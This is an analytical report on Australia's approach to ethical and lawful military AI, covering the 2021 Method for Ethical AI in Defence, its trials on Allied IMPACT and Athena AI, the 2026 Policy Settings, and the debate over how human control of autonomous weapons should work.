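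In the draft, DSTG did not specify the risk threshold or who would decide whether a project had crossed it. The plan had to show how the software would meet the government's "legal and ethical assurance requirements", but the only framework the draft cites is "XXXX Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", where the Xs stand in for a reference number. Devitt and Copeland confirm that Defence had not adopted such a framework, so a contractor in 2021 would have had to plan for requirements that did not yet exist.

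In the trade press, Defence Connect's *Findings from review into ethical AI use in Defence released* credits the tools to workshop participants, but according to DSTG, the organisers developed them. Participants had agreed only that a practical method would be useful. The votes and thresholds therefore do not support the tools themselves, which needed their own trials.

### "Minimally just" AI

The law facet includes an idea from Galliott and Scholz, an ethicist and the then head of TAS. They argue that armed forces should fit weapons with software that prevents attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who are surrendering. They call this "minimally just" AI, or MinAI, and contrast it with "MaxAI", a machine that could also work out which attacks are acceptable.

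Galliott and Scholz argue that recognising a red cross on a roof is easier for a machine than deciding whether an attack is acceptable, because it only has to detect a known shape rather than weigh military advantage against civilian harm. They think that fear of speculative future AI has distracted people from using this simpler technology to make today's weapons comply better with the law. MinAI does not require an autonomous weapon. Engineers could add it to a guided missile whose target a person has chosen, and it would only stop attacks, not start them.

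DSTG gives examples of what it might prevent. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan even though the organisation had reported its location. In 2014, a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. Software that recognised the hospital or the airliner might have diverted the weapon.

One objection is that enemies will exploit the software, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Misusing the emblem is illegal, but DSTG notes that some armed groups have used ambulances as car bombs. Galliott and Scholz consider both such deception and technical attacks on machine learning, and conclude that the moral case for MinAI still stands. They have a point, since sparing a hospital may justify wasting a few missiles. But the number wasted depends on how common the deception becomes, and it would probably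 become more common once enemies knew that it worked.

False alarms are a problem even without deception. Suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes, five of which would hit a protected site by mistake. MinAI detects four of the five, but also raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of the other 995 strikes, or about 20. Only four of the 24 alarms, or one in six, are real. If the software cancels every strike it flags, the air force loses five lawful strikes for each mistake it prevents. If crews can override the software, they will learn that most alarms are false and may start to ignore them. Better software would reduce the problem but not remove it, because mistaken strikes on protected sites should be rare to begin with.

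### A trial on an imagined command system

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes the first formal trial of the Method. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, had about eight weeks to look for ethical risks in a system that let one person direct many uncrewed vehicles.

The model for it was Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had built together. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used it to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, a job that would normally take about 68 people. The operator chooses a task, known as a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. The operator must complete nine steps based on the law of armed conflict before firing a weapon.

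Allied IMPACT was only a proof of technology, so Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a later version that forces could deploy. It would monitor the operator's workload through voice and eye movements, and could hold back information or take over tasks when the operator was too busy.

Gaetjens read the technical documents, interviewed experts and watched a demonstration. She then used an adapted version of the checklist to examine the imagined system under each of the 20 topics. The trial did not use the risk matrix or LEAPP.

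This produced several specific and plausible problems:

- **Hidden information.** Showing less to a busy operator may improve concentration, but the hidden item might turn out to be vital. If the software held back a report that a fishing boat had entered the area, it is unclear whether the operator would be to blame for hitting it.
- **A limited choice of plays.** The operator might see a better course of action and have no way to order it. Letting operators design new plays during a mission could help, but they would need training.
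- **Parts from several countries.** The partners did not fully disclose how their components worked, even to each other, so nobody could test every way in which the parts might interact.
- **Conflicting policies.** Software that checks a plan against the rules needs a way to resolve conflicts between them, and someone has to decide whether the operator may override the result.

Gaetjens and colleagues also suggested that an algorithm that reasons more like a human decision-maker may be more useful to the person who has to approve its advice than a faster or more accurate one.

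*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* recommended Defence-wide policies on who is accountable for decisions made with AI, on education and training, and on data. It acknowledged that there had not been time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly, so some of the policy gaps it identified may have been smaller than they appeared.

They found the Method "comprehensive and effective" but proposed many changes. They thought twenty topics were too many to study equally and wanted a quick screening step that would rate each topic from 1 (little or no risk) to 3 (the team must address it before deployment). They asked for a glossary, a guidebook with worked examples and clearer links between the facets and the tools. They thought the topic of "accountability" was mostly about keeping records, though people would expect it to cover who answers for the outcome. Other suggestions included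 new topics on data and on how people can challenge an AI system's decisions. The work was due to end on 14 February 2021, two days before Defence announced the Method's release, so the suggestions came too late for the published version.

The system was imaginary, so the trial did not change a product. Gaetjens and colleagues wrote seven scenarios to explore the risks further, but testing them was outside the project's scope. The assessors were not independent, because Devitt was also the Method's lead author, and both Devitt and Shanahan were among the experts Gaetjens interviewed. The list of problems is still useful, because readers can judge each one on its merits, but it is harder to know how much the Method helped to find them. An intelligent newcomer with eight weeks and access to the engineers might have found the same problems without it.

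### The Athena AI trial

The second trial involved a real product, Athena AI, which is software that helps people decide whether they may attack a target. It analyses images for civilians, protected symbols and signs of injury or surrender, and alerts the operator to people and objects that must not be attacked. Its designers drew on Galliott and Scholz's idea of minimally just AI, but a person still makes the decision. Trusted Autonomous Systems lists two small companies, Skyborne Technologies and Cyborg Dynamics, as its partners on the project, and both had sent people to the Canberra workshop.

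According to Roberson, Bornstein, Liivoja and colleagues (2022), a former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which someone had to make a difficult decision with little intelligence available. The team used these to design the screen that operators see and to identify the rules that the software would have to apply. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts then discussed how to express the law of war and rules of engagement in code. Their workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the software's performance and any changes in the law.

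The engineers also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of questions from the Open Data Institute, to consider where their data came from and what would happen if the software mislabelled something. They recorded the risks in an ethical risk matrix. At each project milestone, the team checked whether it had dealt with each risk, removed it by changing the design, or still needed to watch it. This is the most detailed public account of the matrix in use.

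Roberson and colleagues link several features of Athena AI to this process. The screen shows the software's confidence level and how likely the blast is to cause damage. Engineers can trace each neural network back to its training data and test results. They keep training and test data separate so that the software is not tested on images it was trained on. To reduce ethical risks, the team also changed how it trained the AI. A careful company might adopt many of these practices anyway, and there is no version of Athena AI built without the Method for comparison.

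The case study does not report how often the software misses a civilian or a sign of surrender. That figure matters because an operator may take the absence of a warning as permission to attack. If Athena AI marks nine of the ten civilians in a street, the tenth could be in more danger than if the operator had searched the picture without help. Roberson and colleagues address this partly through training that teaches operators when to cross-check the software's output, but nobody can tell how much cross-checking is enough without error rates.

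The trial was also somewhat circular. The Athena AI project began in 2018, before the Canberra workshop, and some of its working methods became tools in the Method, so it is unsurprising that the tools suited the project. The assessors were also close to the work. Of the six authors, four worked for TAS, which supported the project, and one worked for Athena AI. Devitt and Scholz co-wrote both the Method and the case study. Roberson and colleagues expected testing to provide a more robust review. It was to include a human factors evaluation by a DSTG team, which they describe as independent. That team would be separate from the company, though DSTG had published the Method.

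Neither trial compared the Method with anything else. A better test would give the same design to several teams, have half of them use the Method and the rest use ordinary risk management, and ask outside reviewers to count the serious problems that each team found and fixed. This would show whether the Method helps engineers find problems they would otherwise miss, or mainly helps them document problems they already know about. The test would cost little compared with a weapons program.

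### Use since 2021

Outside observers received the Method well. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, calls it "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies". The study groups Australia with France as allies that have articulated an approach. Stanley-Lockman liked that the tools gave Defence a way to check whether contractors had acted on the ethical risks they identified. This praise was for the tools' design, since there was hardly any experience of using them at the time.

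Devitt and Copeland proposed building LEAPP into the way Defence buys equipment. Defence takes each project through four phases, from strategy and concepts to service and disposal, with government decisions between them. Ministers could read a contractor's plan before approving a purchase. Companies would also know Defence's ethical requirements before offering a product and could design for them from the start.

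There is no public sign that Defence has required a contractor to submit a LEAPP. Devitt and Copeland cite three examples as evidence that the method has been used: Athena AI, the Allied IMPACT case study and a trial in an AI research program that Australia shares with its allies. None of these is a Defence purchase that required a LEAPP. In 2022, Roberson and colleagues were still arguing that ethical design would need mandates, for instance in Defence's rules for buying and testing equipment.

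In a brochure, Athena AI (2023) lists Army headquarters and DSTG's weapons division among its customers and promotes its data checks and planning for Article 36 reviews. The company evidently thought that careful legal work would help it sell, which is a good sign for voluntary use of the Method. But a sale does not show that the customer required the Method or checked how the company had applied it.

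TAS's Responsible AI for Defence toolkit, which Defence Connect describes as a way to identify and manage legal, regulatory and ethical issues, kept the approach available to companies but again didn't require them to use it. Outsiders rarely see the full list of documents that a Defence contract requires, so some contractors may have written a LEAPP without announcing it. Defence could settle the question by publishing how many of its AI contracts have required one, which would reveal nothing about any weapon.

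## The 2026 policy on responsible use of AI in Defence

In March 2026, five years after DSTG released the Method, the Australian Department of Defence published its own AI principles for the first time, in an 11-page document titled *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The document commits Defence to use AI lawfully, follow five principles and apply controls in proportion to the risk. Unlike the Method, which only reported what workshop participants thought, the Policy Settings are official. They cover office chatbots and maintenance software as well as weapons.

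The government already had an AI policy for the public service, in force since September 2024, but it did not apply to Defence or the intelligence agencies. iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI* reports that other federal agencies had to make someone accountable for carrying it out and publish a statement on their use of AI within six months. In January 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) described an updated version, with new requirements starting in June and December. The Policy Settings still refer to the 2024 version and contain no deadlines.

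### Whom and what the policy covers

The policy applies to the Department of Defence, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency. It covers two intelligence organisations within the department, but the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic spying and cyber operations, follows its own ethical AI framework. Staff must apply the policy from the first research on a system through to its decommissioning.

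Defence follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in defining AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that recognises tanks fits this definition. A landmine, which the ICRC counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, does not fit because pressure just closes a switch. A ship's gun that follows fixed rules is a borderline case. The policy is therefore not specifically about autonomous weapons, a term that appears only in a footnote about a parliamentary inquiry.

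The policy has limited legal force. It uses the word "must" throughout, but Parliament did not enact it, and Defence specified no penalty for ignoring it and no process for granting exceptions. The law of war and the statutes on public administration bind officials with or without the policy. Where the policy goes further than those laws, for example by requiring AI to be explainable, its effect will depend on the orders, doctrine and contracts that Defence writes to apply it.

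### The three obligations

**Lawfulness** covers Australian and international law, including human rights law. Anyone working on AI in a weapon system must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" on whether and when it needs an Article 36 review.

The Policy Settings paraphrase the treaty loosely. Under Article 36, lawyers check whether using a weapon would be unlawful in any circumstances. Under the Policy Settings, a review is meant to ensure that a weapon's "employment in some, or all circumstances, is lawful", so a weapon that was lawful only in mid-ocean would pass. The loose wording probably makes little practical difference, because the treaty still applies and Defence's lawyers have a fuller guide, but it could mislead a project manager who read only the policy.

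The lawfulness section also introduces the "Accountable Officer", an identifiable official who answers for what an AI capability does. A different official takes over as the capability moves between life-cycle stages, such as from acquisition into service, and staff must document each handover. Officers can delegate the work but not the accountability. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution, and nobody can pass accountability to a machine.

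Defence's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who all deal with equipment rather than operations. A commander who orders a strike answers for that order under both the policy and the law of war. It is less clear whether a commander ever becomes the Accountable Officer for the software that recommended the strike.

**The values-based principles** start with this individual accountability. The other four differ in how much they demand:

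- Reliable and secure systems must perform dependably in "well-defined use cases", withstand interference and have provisions for failure. Testers can check this once somebody has defined the use case.
- Explainable systems must let people trace how inputs relate to outputs and must "meaningfully accommodate" interaction with people, which is much harder to test.
- To limit bias and harm, designers must make it possible to detect and correct problems that they could reasonably anticipate.
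- The human-centric principle only requires Defence to consider the effects on people. A team could find the effects serious and go ahead without breaching it.

**Proportionate controls** include testing, training, incident reviews and after-action evaluation. The Accountable Officer must record and accept the technology's risks and limits, and ensure the technology has an appropriate "control model", which describes how people and the AI interact during operations. Defence's examples range from a human in the loop to "Machine-Machine-Teaming". Defence calls human judgement "central" to lawful use but doesn't reserve any particular decision for a person, or specify which risks require which model.

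The table translates these obligations into tasks for three people. Contractors' tasks are an inference, because the Policy Settings do not mention contractors.

| Obligation | Project manager | Commander | Contractor, if the contract requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Gets early legal advice and documents handovers | Uses the tool within the law and any conditions from the legal review | Gives the lawyers technical data |
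| Principles | Defines the use case and checks for bias | Exercises "informed judgement and care" | Builds in records that let people trace an output |
| Controls | Arranges tests and records the limits | Follows the control model and reports incidents | Reports faults and tests updates |

Contracts matter because companies write most of the software. SIPRI (2026) studied how governments are changing their buying procedures to get military AI faster, and argues that they should use the same changes to implement their legal obligations and policy commitments. Defence already has a draft document for this purpose, the Method's LEAPP, but the Policy Settings do not refer to it.

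### One targeting tool under the policy

Suppose Defence buys software that searches drone video for mobile missile launchers and recommends them as targets. A person decides on every strike, so the software is not an autonomous weapon, but the 2026 policy still covers it.

The first Accountable Officer is the design authority. The project manager asks the lawyers whether the tool needs an Article 36 review, because the treaty covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. Some of the team think it doesn't need one, because the policy refers to AI "in a weapon system" and this is a program on a laptop. The manager defines the use case as finding launchers in open desert by day, and writes a contract that requires the company to hand over its test data and log every recommendation.

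In trials, the software finds 94 of 100 launchers. It also labels 6 of 100 mobile cranes as launchers, because a folded crane on a truck looks much like a missile on its transporter. After the company retrains it with pictures of cranes, it mislabels 2 of 100. The design authority records the remaining errors and notes that nobody has tested the tool in a forest. When the tool enters service, the capability manager accepts those risks in writing and becomes the Accountable Officer. Under the control model, an analyst must check the video before a commander approves a strike.

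A year later, the ADF sends a force to a wooded region and wants to take the tool. The region is outside the use case, so the company supplies an update trained on forest images. The policy calls for Article 36 reviews "as required throughout the technology life cycle" but does not list the events that require one. This capability manager sends the update back to the testers and lawyers, but another might have loaded it the same day without a review.

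If a strike then destroys a crane and kills its driver, investigators can find out which version of the software was running, who accepted the risk that it would mistake cranes for launchers, and whether the analyst checked the video. The capability manager has to answer for fielding a tool with a known weakness, and the commander for approving the strike. But it may be hard to decide whether either did anything wrong, because Defence has not specified how many such errors are acceptable or how carefully the analyst had to check the video.

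### What survives from the nine stages and the Method

The Policy Settings contain many of the ideas behind the "system of control", especially those from the beginning and end of the sequence, but do not use the phrase.

| Stage in the 2019 paper | In the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Yes, as the first obligation |
| 2. Design and development | Yes, the principles apply from research onwards |
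| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Yes, but without a procedure for testing |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Partly: an official accepts the risks and users receive training |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | No |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Partly: use cases and recorded limits |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Only the general duty to train users |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Only delegation through the chain of command |
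| 9. After-action evaluation | Yes, under the same name |

The missing stages are mostly those in which commanders prepare and conduct an operation. The policy does not mention rules of engagement or targeting. Defence covers both in other documents, so it has not abandoned these controls. But the policy does not explain how a limit that an Accountable Officer has recorded, such as "not tested in forest", gets into a commander's orders. Sanders had already found this gap in the nine stages.

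Each of the Method's five facets has a counterpart in the policy. For example, responsibility became the accountability principle, and traceability is now part of being explainable. The policy leaves out the Method's checklist, risk matrix and LEAPP, and does not list the Method among its related documents. It also omits several of the Method's topics, including protected symbols, surrender, de-escalation and supply chains.

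The Accountable Officer role improves on both earlier documents. The Method's risk matrix named a person for each job, but no single official for the whole system. If staff document every handover, an investigator can also find out who accepted a given risk, even years later.

### What critics found missing

The Conversation's article of 25 March called the policy an important step but said it read "more like a statement of intent". According to the article, the policy has little on funding, monitoring, reporting or how the Army, Navy and Air Force would carry out the requirements, and no detail on how Defence would test military AI. The article praised the commitment to Article 36 reviews, which it said few states have made. Australia was already reviewing its weapons, so the policy's main contribution to these reviews is to draw AI project teams' attention to the duty.

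The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, established in 2024, is responsible for checking compliance. Under the policy, the centre "governs, manages and accelerates" Defence's use of AI, so it has to both promote the technology and police it. Parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for the intelligence agencies, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security provide independent oversight. The policy does not require any of these bodies to examine an AI system before Defence uses it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* proposes a review mechanism within the ADF to examine high-risk systems before they are used.

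An article on The Cove argues that the March policy gives commanders principles but no operational standard. In its scenario, a partner country's AI recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander, who did not build the model and cannot fully audit it, has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article also argues that published Australian doctrine does not settle whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies.

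The target in the scenario is one of seven on a list. If all seven had a confidence of 0.94, the scores were accurate probabilities, and the errors were independent, the chance that all seven recommendations were correct would be 0.94 to the seventh power, or about 65 per cent. A commander who approved all of them would have about a one-in-three chance of ordering at least one mistaken strike. The phrase "informed judgement and care" gives little guidance on whether 0.94 is good enough.

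The article suggests procedures that units could try now. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any doubts about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask five set questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. These steps would require few resources, but a unit would have to find out whether it could complete them in 90 seconds.

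Other critics worry more about the pace of investment. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) notes that the government plans to spend about A$425 billion on military capability by 2035–36, including A$12 billion to A$15 billion on uncrewed systems. The policy brief behind that article, Turillazzi's *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, proposes a "slow mode" for decision-support software that would require stronger evidence in a crisis and make the system display its uncertainty. Turillazzi also wants Australia to publish what it will not automate, partly so that rivals do not assume the worst.

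### The objection that the policy is too strict

The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), written by someone at an electronic warfare company, makes the opposite complaint. It concerns jammers that learn in the field to disrupt radio signals they have never encountered. Drones make the issue urgent. At a 2025 exercise in Estonia, about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day.

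The article argues that a learning jammer could never meet the explainability principle, because nobody can trace inputs to outputs through a model with billions of parameters. It also argues that officials who are personally accountable for outcomes would avoid fielding a system they could not fully predict. It accepts such a standard for AI that helps to kill people. For a jammer, whose effects are usually reversible, it proposes judging officials by how rigorously they tested and supervised the system.

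The company has a commercial interest in looser rules, but its objection is based on a real ambiguity. "Traceable" could mean that engineers can explain every step inside the model, which would exclude most modern AI. It could also mean that a log records what the jammer received, what it did and which software version it was running, a requirement that a learning system could meet. Accountability is also unclear, because Defence makes officials accountable for "outcomes" but elsewhere in the policy refers to impacts they could reasonably anticipate.

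Defence could resolve much of this in guidance without rewriting the policy, because the policy already allows lighter controls where the risk is lower. The guidance would still have to account for where a jammer operates, since a signal that harms nobody when it cuts a drone's control link over an empty sea might block calls to an ambulance near a town.

### What Defence has said since

In August 2026, Paul Robards and Andrew Seedhouse, Defence's chief data officer and AI strategist, discussed these questions on a podcast (Veñegas, 2026, *From hardware to algorithms*). They presented AI as an aid to decisions, with commanders keeping the final say, and described testing systems in controlled digital environments and on test ranges before deployment. They gave some detail on testing, but not the pass marks, budgets or deadlines that critics had asked for.

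The assurance about the final say also goes further than the written policy. Croft, in *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits*, likewise reported that a human would make the "final button press", but the Policy Settings contain no such rule. The final say would be the approval of each strike for the missile-launcher tool, but for the radar-hunting munition described earlier it might be the decision to launch, 20 minutes before the weapon found its target. Defence would need to specify which of these it means before anyone could hold it to the assurance.

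### How British and American rules compare

The United Kingdom has put more of its policy into practice than Australia has. It adopted a defence AI strategy in 2022 and issued a directive, *Dependable AI in Defence*, in November 2024. According to The Conversation, it has also appointed officers for responsible AI in each part of the Ministry of Defence, and in 2025 it published a progress report. The directive calls for "appropriate human oversight", which is about as flexible as Australia's "appropriate control model". Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new British government has since strengthened its commitment to its military AI plans.

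The United States adopted ethical principles in 2020 and, in 2022, a detailed plan for applying them. Its January 2026 AI strategy then emphasised speed and lethality. It mandates "any lawful use" of AI and directs officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Under the Australian policy, being lawful is only the first of three obligations. A lawful system whose outputs nobody could trace would be allowed under "any lawful use" but would breach Australia's explainability principle.

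The American rules are stricter in one respect, though. A 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review autonomous weapons that select and engage targets. Australia's policy has no equivalent rule for autonomous weapons. It requires an Accountable Officer to ensure an appropriate control model but does not specify how senior that officer must be.

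### Shared AUKUS systems

These differences will matter most in equipment that Australia develops with its two AUKUS partners. On 30 May 2026, the three governments announced the first major project under Pillar II, the advanced technology part of AUKUS. National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026) describes it as joint development of payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the payloads will include weapons and work across all three fleets, with deliveries from 2027. The partners are also connecting their command systems. The Australian Department of Defence reports that they used a shared command hub to exchange mission and sensor data in near real time during a March 2026 experiment in England.

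Suppose an American company supplies the target-recognition software for a shared undersea weapon and refuses to reveal how the software was trained. The US Navy might field the weapon as soon as its own lawyers and reviewers approve it. An Australian Accountable Officer would have to document the software's limits without knowing them all. The officer could reject the weapon, restrict it to waters where Australia has tested it, or accept in writing that some limits are unknown. The policy appears to allow the last option, because it sets no minimum level of evidence.

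Software updates would cause repeated problems. If the American fleet updated weekly and Australia needed a month to test each version, the same weapon would run different software in the two navies. One version might classify a sonar contact as a submarine while the other classified it as a whale. Australia could avoid this by accepting American test results, but it would then rely on another country's view of how many errors are acceptable.

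An ally's decisions can also change a shared tool for reasons unrelated to the battlefield. The Cove's article cites the dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic. The government ended the company's federal contract in February 2026, and courts then ruled both for and against the company. If a supplier's model were part of a shared targeting tool, a similar dispute could force the partners to replace the model. Australian lawyers would then need to decide whether the replacement required a new review. The article recommends a published rule on this for software that supports targeting decisions.

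The three countries also differ in how they divide authority over war between government, legislature and military, and in their practices for military command and accountability (UNSW, 2026). Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, add that AI can shape which options commanders see and how long they have to choose. If an American tool ranked targets by American rules, an Australian commander could reject any target on the list but might never see one the software had left out. The Cove's article argues that Australians working with allies already operate, in practice, to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool.

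The partners can share equipment safely without identical policies. They could agree on a common file for each system, containing its test results, the source of its training data, its known weaknesses and a record of every update. Each country would then apply its own law and decide how much risk to accept. Australia would have to secure access to that file in the project agreement, because it would have less bargaining power once it depended on the weapon.

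## Whether control spread over many stages is still human control

Australia has argued since 2019 that people control an autonomous weapon through the whole series of decisions that leads to its use. Critics agree that those decisions matter, but say they amount to human control only if someone understands the attack while it is happening and can stop it.

### The argument against a single standard

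Australia's argument runs as follows:

1. People already control the use of force at many points, most of them long before an attack.
2. The point at which a human decision is most useful varies with the weapon and the setting.
3. A single standard for the moment of attack would therefore be too strict for some weapons and too weak for others.
4. Governments should make the whole sequence of controls rigorous instead of adding such a standard.

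Armed forces already rely on control at a distance when people do all the fighting. Under "mission command", a senior officer sets a goal and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it. Mark McCallum argued in 2019 in The Forge, a Department of Defence website, that senior leaders trust the training and checks behind the people who act, and so accept personal liability for outcomes they took no direct part in. He thought Defence could build trust in autonomous systems the same way, with qualifications and regular retests like those for aircrew. An article in Just Security likewise treats human control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators.

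The comparison with a subordinate is imperfect. A lieutenant who finds families in the target area can see that the order no longer makes sense, and is accountable for ignoring them. A munition detects only what its designers programmed it to look for, and it cannot be held accountable. McCallum also suspected that people would rather trust each other than software when their own lives or liability were at stake. Consistent with this, the campaign group SafeGround (2025) reports that cadets surveyed at the Australian Defence Force Academy were less willing to deploy with autonomous systems in scenarios with less human control.

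In a 2019 statement that DSTG quotes, General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, called human discretion at some point important, but said "that point of interface will vary". For example, the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds for each missile, so the captain's earlier decision to switch the gun to automatic matters more than anything they could decide during the attack. In an air strike on a building that planners have studied for a week, the useful moment to exercise discretion is just before the pilot releases the bomb, when somebody can still check who is nearby.

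Australia is right that no single procedure suits every weapon. Requiring a person to approve every shot could leave a ship defenceless against a salvo. Requiring approval only for the launch would suit the ship, but it would also let a munition search for targets over a city for a day.

Opponents of Australia's approach agree that controls need to vary. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe an exercise in which experts considered fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The exercise suggested that no combination of controls would suit every case. The report still proposes a general requirement, which specifies the result but not how to achieve it. Users would need "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and would have to exercise their own judgement and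 intent in each attack.

The proportionality rule already applies one standard to rifles, artillery and aircraft. It sets no numerical threshold and leads to different decisions in different places. The objection that one standard cannot suit every weapon is therefore a reason to reject a fixed procedure, such as approving each shot, but it is a weak argument against a general standard such as "reasonable certainty". Australia could object instead that "reasonable certainty" is too general to add anything to the law commanders already follow.

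### The argument for someone who can stop the attack

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. The law of war requires people to judge a particular attack in the circumstances at the time.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, and circumstances can change after activation.
3. Design, testing and training depend on assumptions about those circumstances, and cannot correct the assumptions once they fail.
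4. Unless the surroundings are very predictable, somebody must therefore understand the attack as it unfolds and be able to stop it.

Boulanin and colleagues see difficulties in leaving the legal judgement to software. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit, while a weapon works from measurements such as heat, shape or radio signals. A target's status and a strike's effects can also change with the circumstances. They conclude that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control at the point of use.

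Boulanin and colleagues want a person to supervise the weapon, but they do not require that person to approve every shot. They accept that a weapon that attacks only equipment might need no supervision in some narrow circumstances, if its users can be sure that no civilians are at risk. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) says that to control an attack, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a radio link.

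Experts at the workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC report disagreed about whether autonomous weapons will always need supervision. Some thought more sophisticated weapons would need less human control during an attack. Others thought the law requires people to make the judgements in an attack, however good the software becomes. Both groups still expected users to control the weapon's settings, the environment it operates in, and how people interact with it.

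Campaigners also raise an ethical objection that better software would not resolve. Human Rights Watch (2024), addressing Australia directly, argues that using a weapon without meaningful human control "effectively delegates life-and-death decisions to machines". SafeGround complains that Defence's work on AI ethics does not acknowledge this as the core problem. On this view, it would be wrong to use a weapon that selected people to kill, even if it never hit a civilian, because nobody would have decided that a particular person should die. It would also remove the chance of mercy, because a soldier may hold fire when the law allows a shot, while a weapon that has matched its target profile will strike unless someone intervenes.

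The usual reply is that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than a human crew, as Vine thought might one day happen, insisting on the crew means more civilians die. Accuracy tests could show whether Vine was right, but not whether a person should make the decision anyway.

### A weapon launched five hours before it strikes

This case and its numbers are invented. A long-range version of the radar-hunting munition can stay in the air for six hours. Its camera detects vehicles but not people on foot, so the lawyers have approved it only for uninhabited areas. At 6 am the commander studies new imagery of an uninhabited valley, finds no civilians and launches the munition. The valley is beyond radio range, so no crew can watch or recall the munition.

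At 9 am fighting breaks out in a nearby town, and 30 people flee on foot into the valley. They stop to rest beside a road. At 11 am an enemy radar 80 metres away switches on. The munition recognises the signal, finds no vehicles nearby and dives.

The commander's judgement at 6 am may have been sound, but the munition acted on it five hours later. A simple model shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date. If groups of civilians enter the valley at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one group enters within *t* hours is:

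1 − e^(−*t*/10)

That is about 6 per cent for a 40-minute flight and 39 per cent for five hours. The rate can also change. Once people start fleeing the town, a group might enter every hour, which would raise the chance over the next two hours to 86 per cent. A planner who calculated the risk correctly at dawn would then be using the wrong rate.

Lawyers disagree about when this attack began. Boulanin and colleagues say it began at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anything in its area that matches the target profile. On that reading, the attack lasted five hours, and throughout that time there was a duty to cancel it if excessive civilian harm became apparent. But the commander had no view of the valley, so could not have seen such harm. On another interpretation, an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, so this one would have begun hours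 after the last human decision.

A defender of the Australian approach could point out that a cruise missile may also fly for an hour or more, and that civilians may walk up to its target in the meantime. Armed forces accept that risk. But planners know which building the missile will hit and roughly when, so they can have a drone watch that one place, while for the munition they would have to watch the whole valley all morning.

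Sanders gives the strongest reply on Australia's behalf, which is that people can bar a weapon in advance from strikes it cannot assess. Here they could have ruled out any place civilians might reach on foot during the flight. The munition would then never have entered the valley, and nobody would have needed to supervise it there.

This reply works, but anyone who gives it must accept that the lawfulness of the strike depends on circumstances at 11 am, which the earlier stages could not assess. Withdrawing the weapon protects the 30 people, but this approach requires planners to foresee what might go wrong. They know that the camera cannot detect people on foot, but they may not think of a field hospital that moves in overnight. A person watching the video might notice the tents, even if nobody had listed them as a hazard.

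The alternatives have costs too.

| Control | Effect in this case | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 40-minute time limit | The flight ends before the people arrive | The munition has far less chance of finding a radar |
| Bar on places that people can reach on foot | The munition never enters the valley | It excludes most land near towns and relies on foresight |
| Live video and a crew that can recall the munition | The crew may see the people and stop the attack | The enemy can jam the radio, and a tired crew may miss them |
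| Live video, plus automatic ditching if the link fails | As above, and jamming cannot leave the munition unsupervised | The enemy can defeat the weapon with a jammer |

If Australia applied Sanders's standard strictly, unsupervised weapons would operate mainly over open sea and empty desert. The ICRC would allow them in few other places. If Australia applied the standard loosely, civilians' safety would depend on how much uncertainty a commander would accept.

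### Old procedures and missing standards

Sanders calls the nine-stage scheme "a useful scaffold" but sees its main strengths as possible weaknesses. Staff understand it and it needs few additional resources because it mostly reframes existing procedures. For the same reason, officials could adopt it superficially, relabelling their current work without considering what autonomy changes.

Renaming a procedure does no harm if the procedure works. But a long record of using these stages with rifles is weak evidence that they can control a weapon that selects its own targets. Defence would have to show this separately, perhaps by running a case like the valley through all nine stages and publishing which of them would have prevented the strike.

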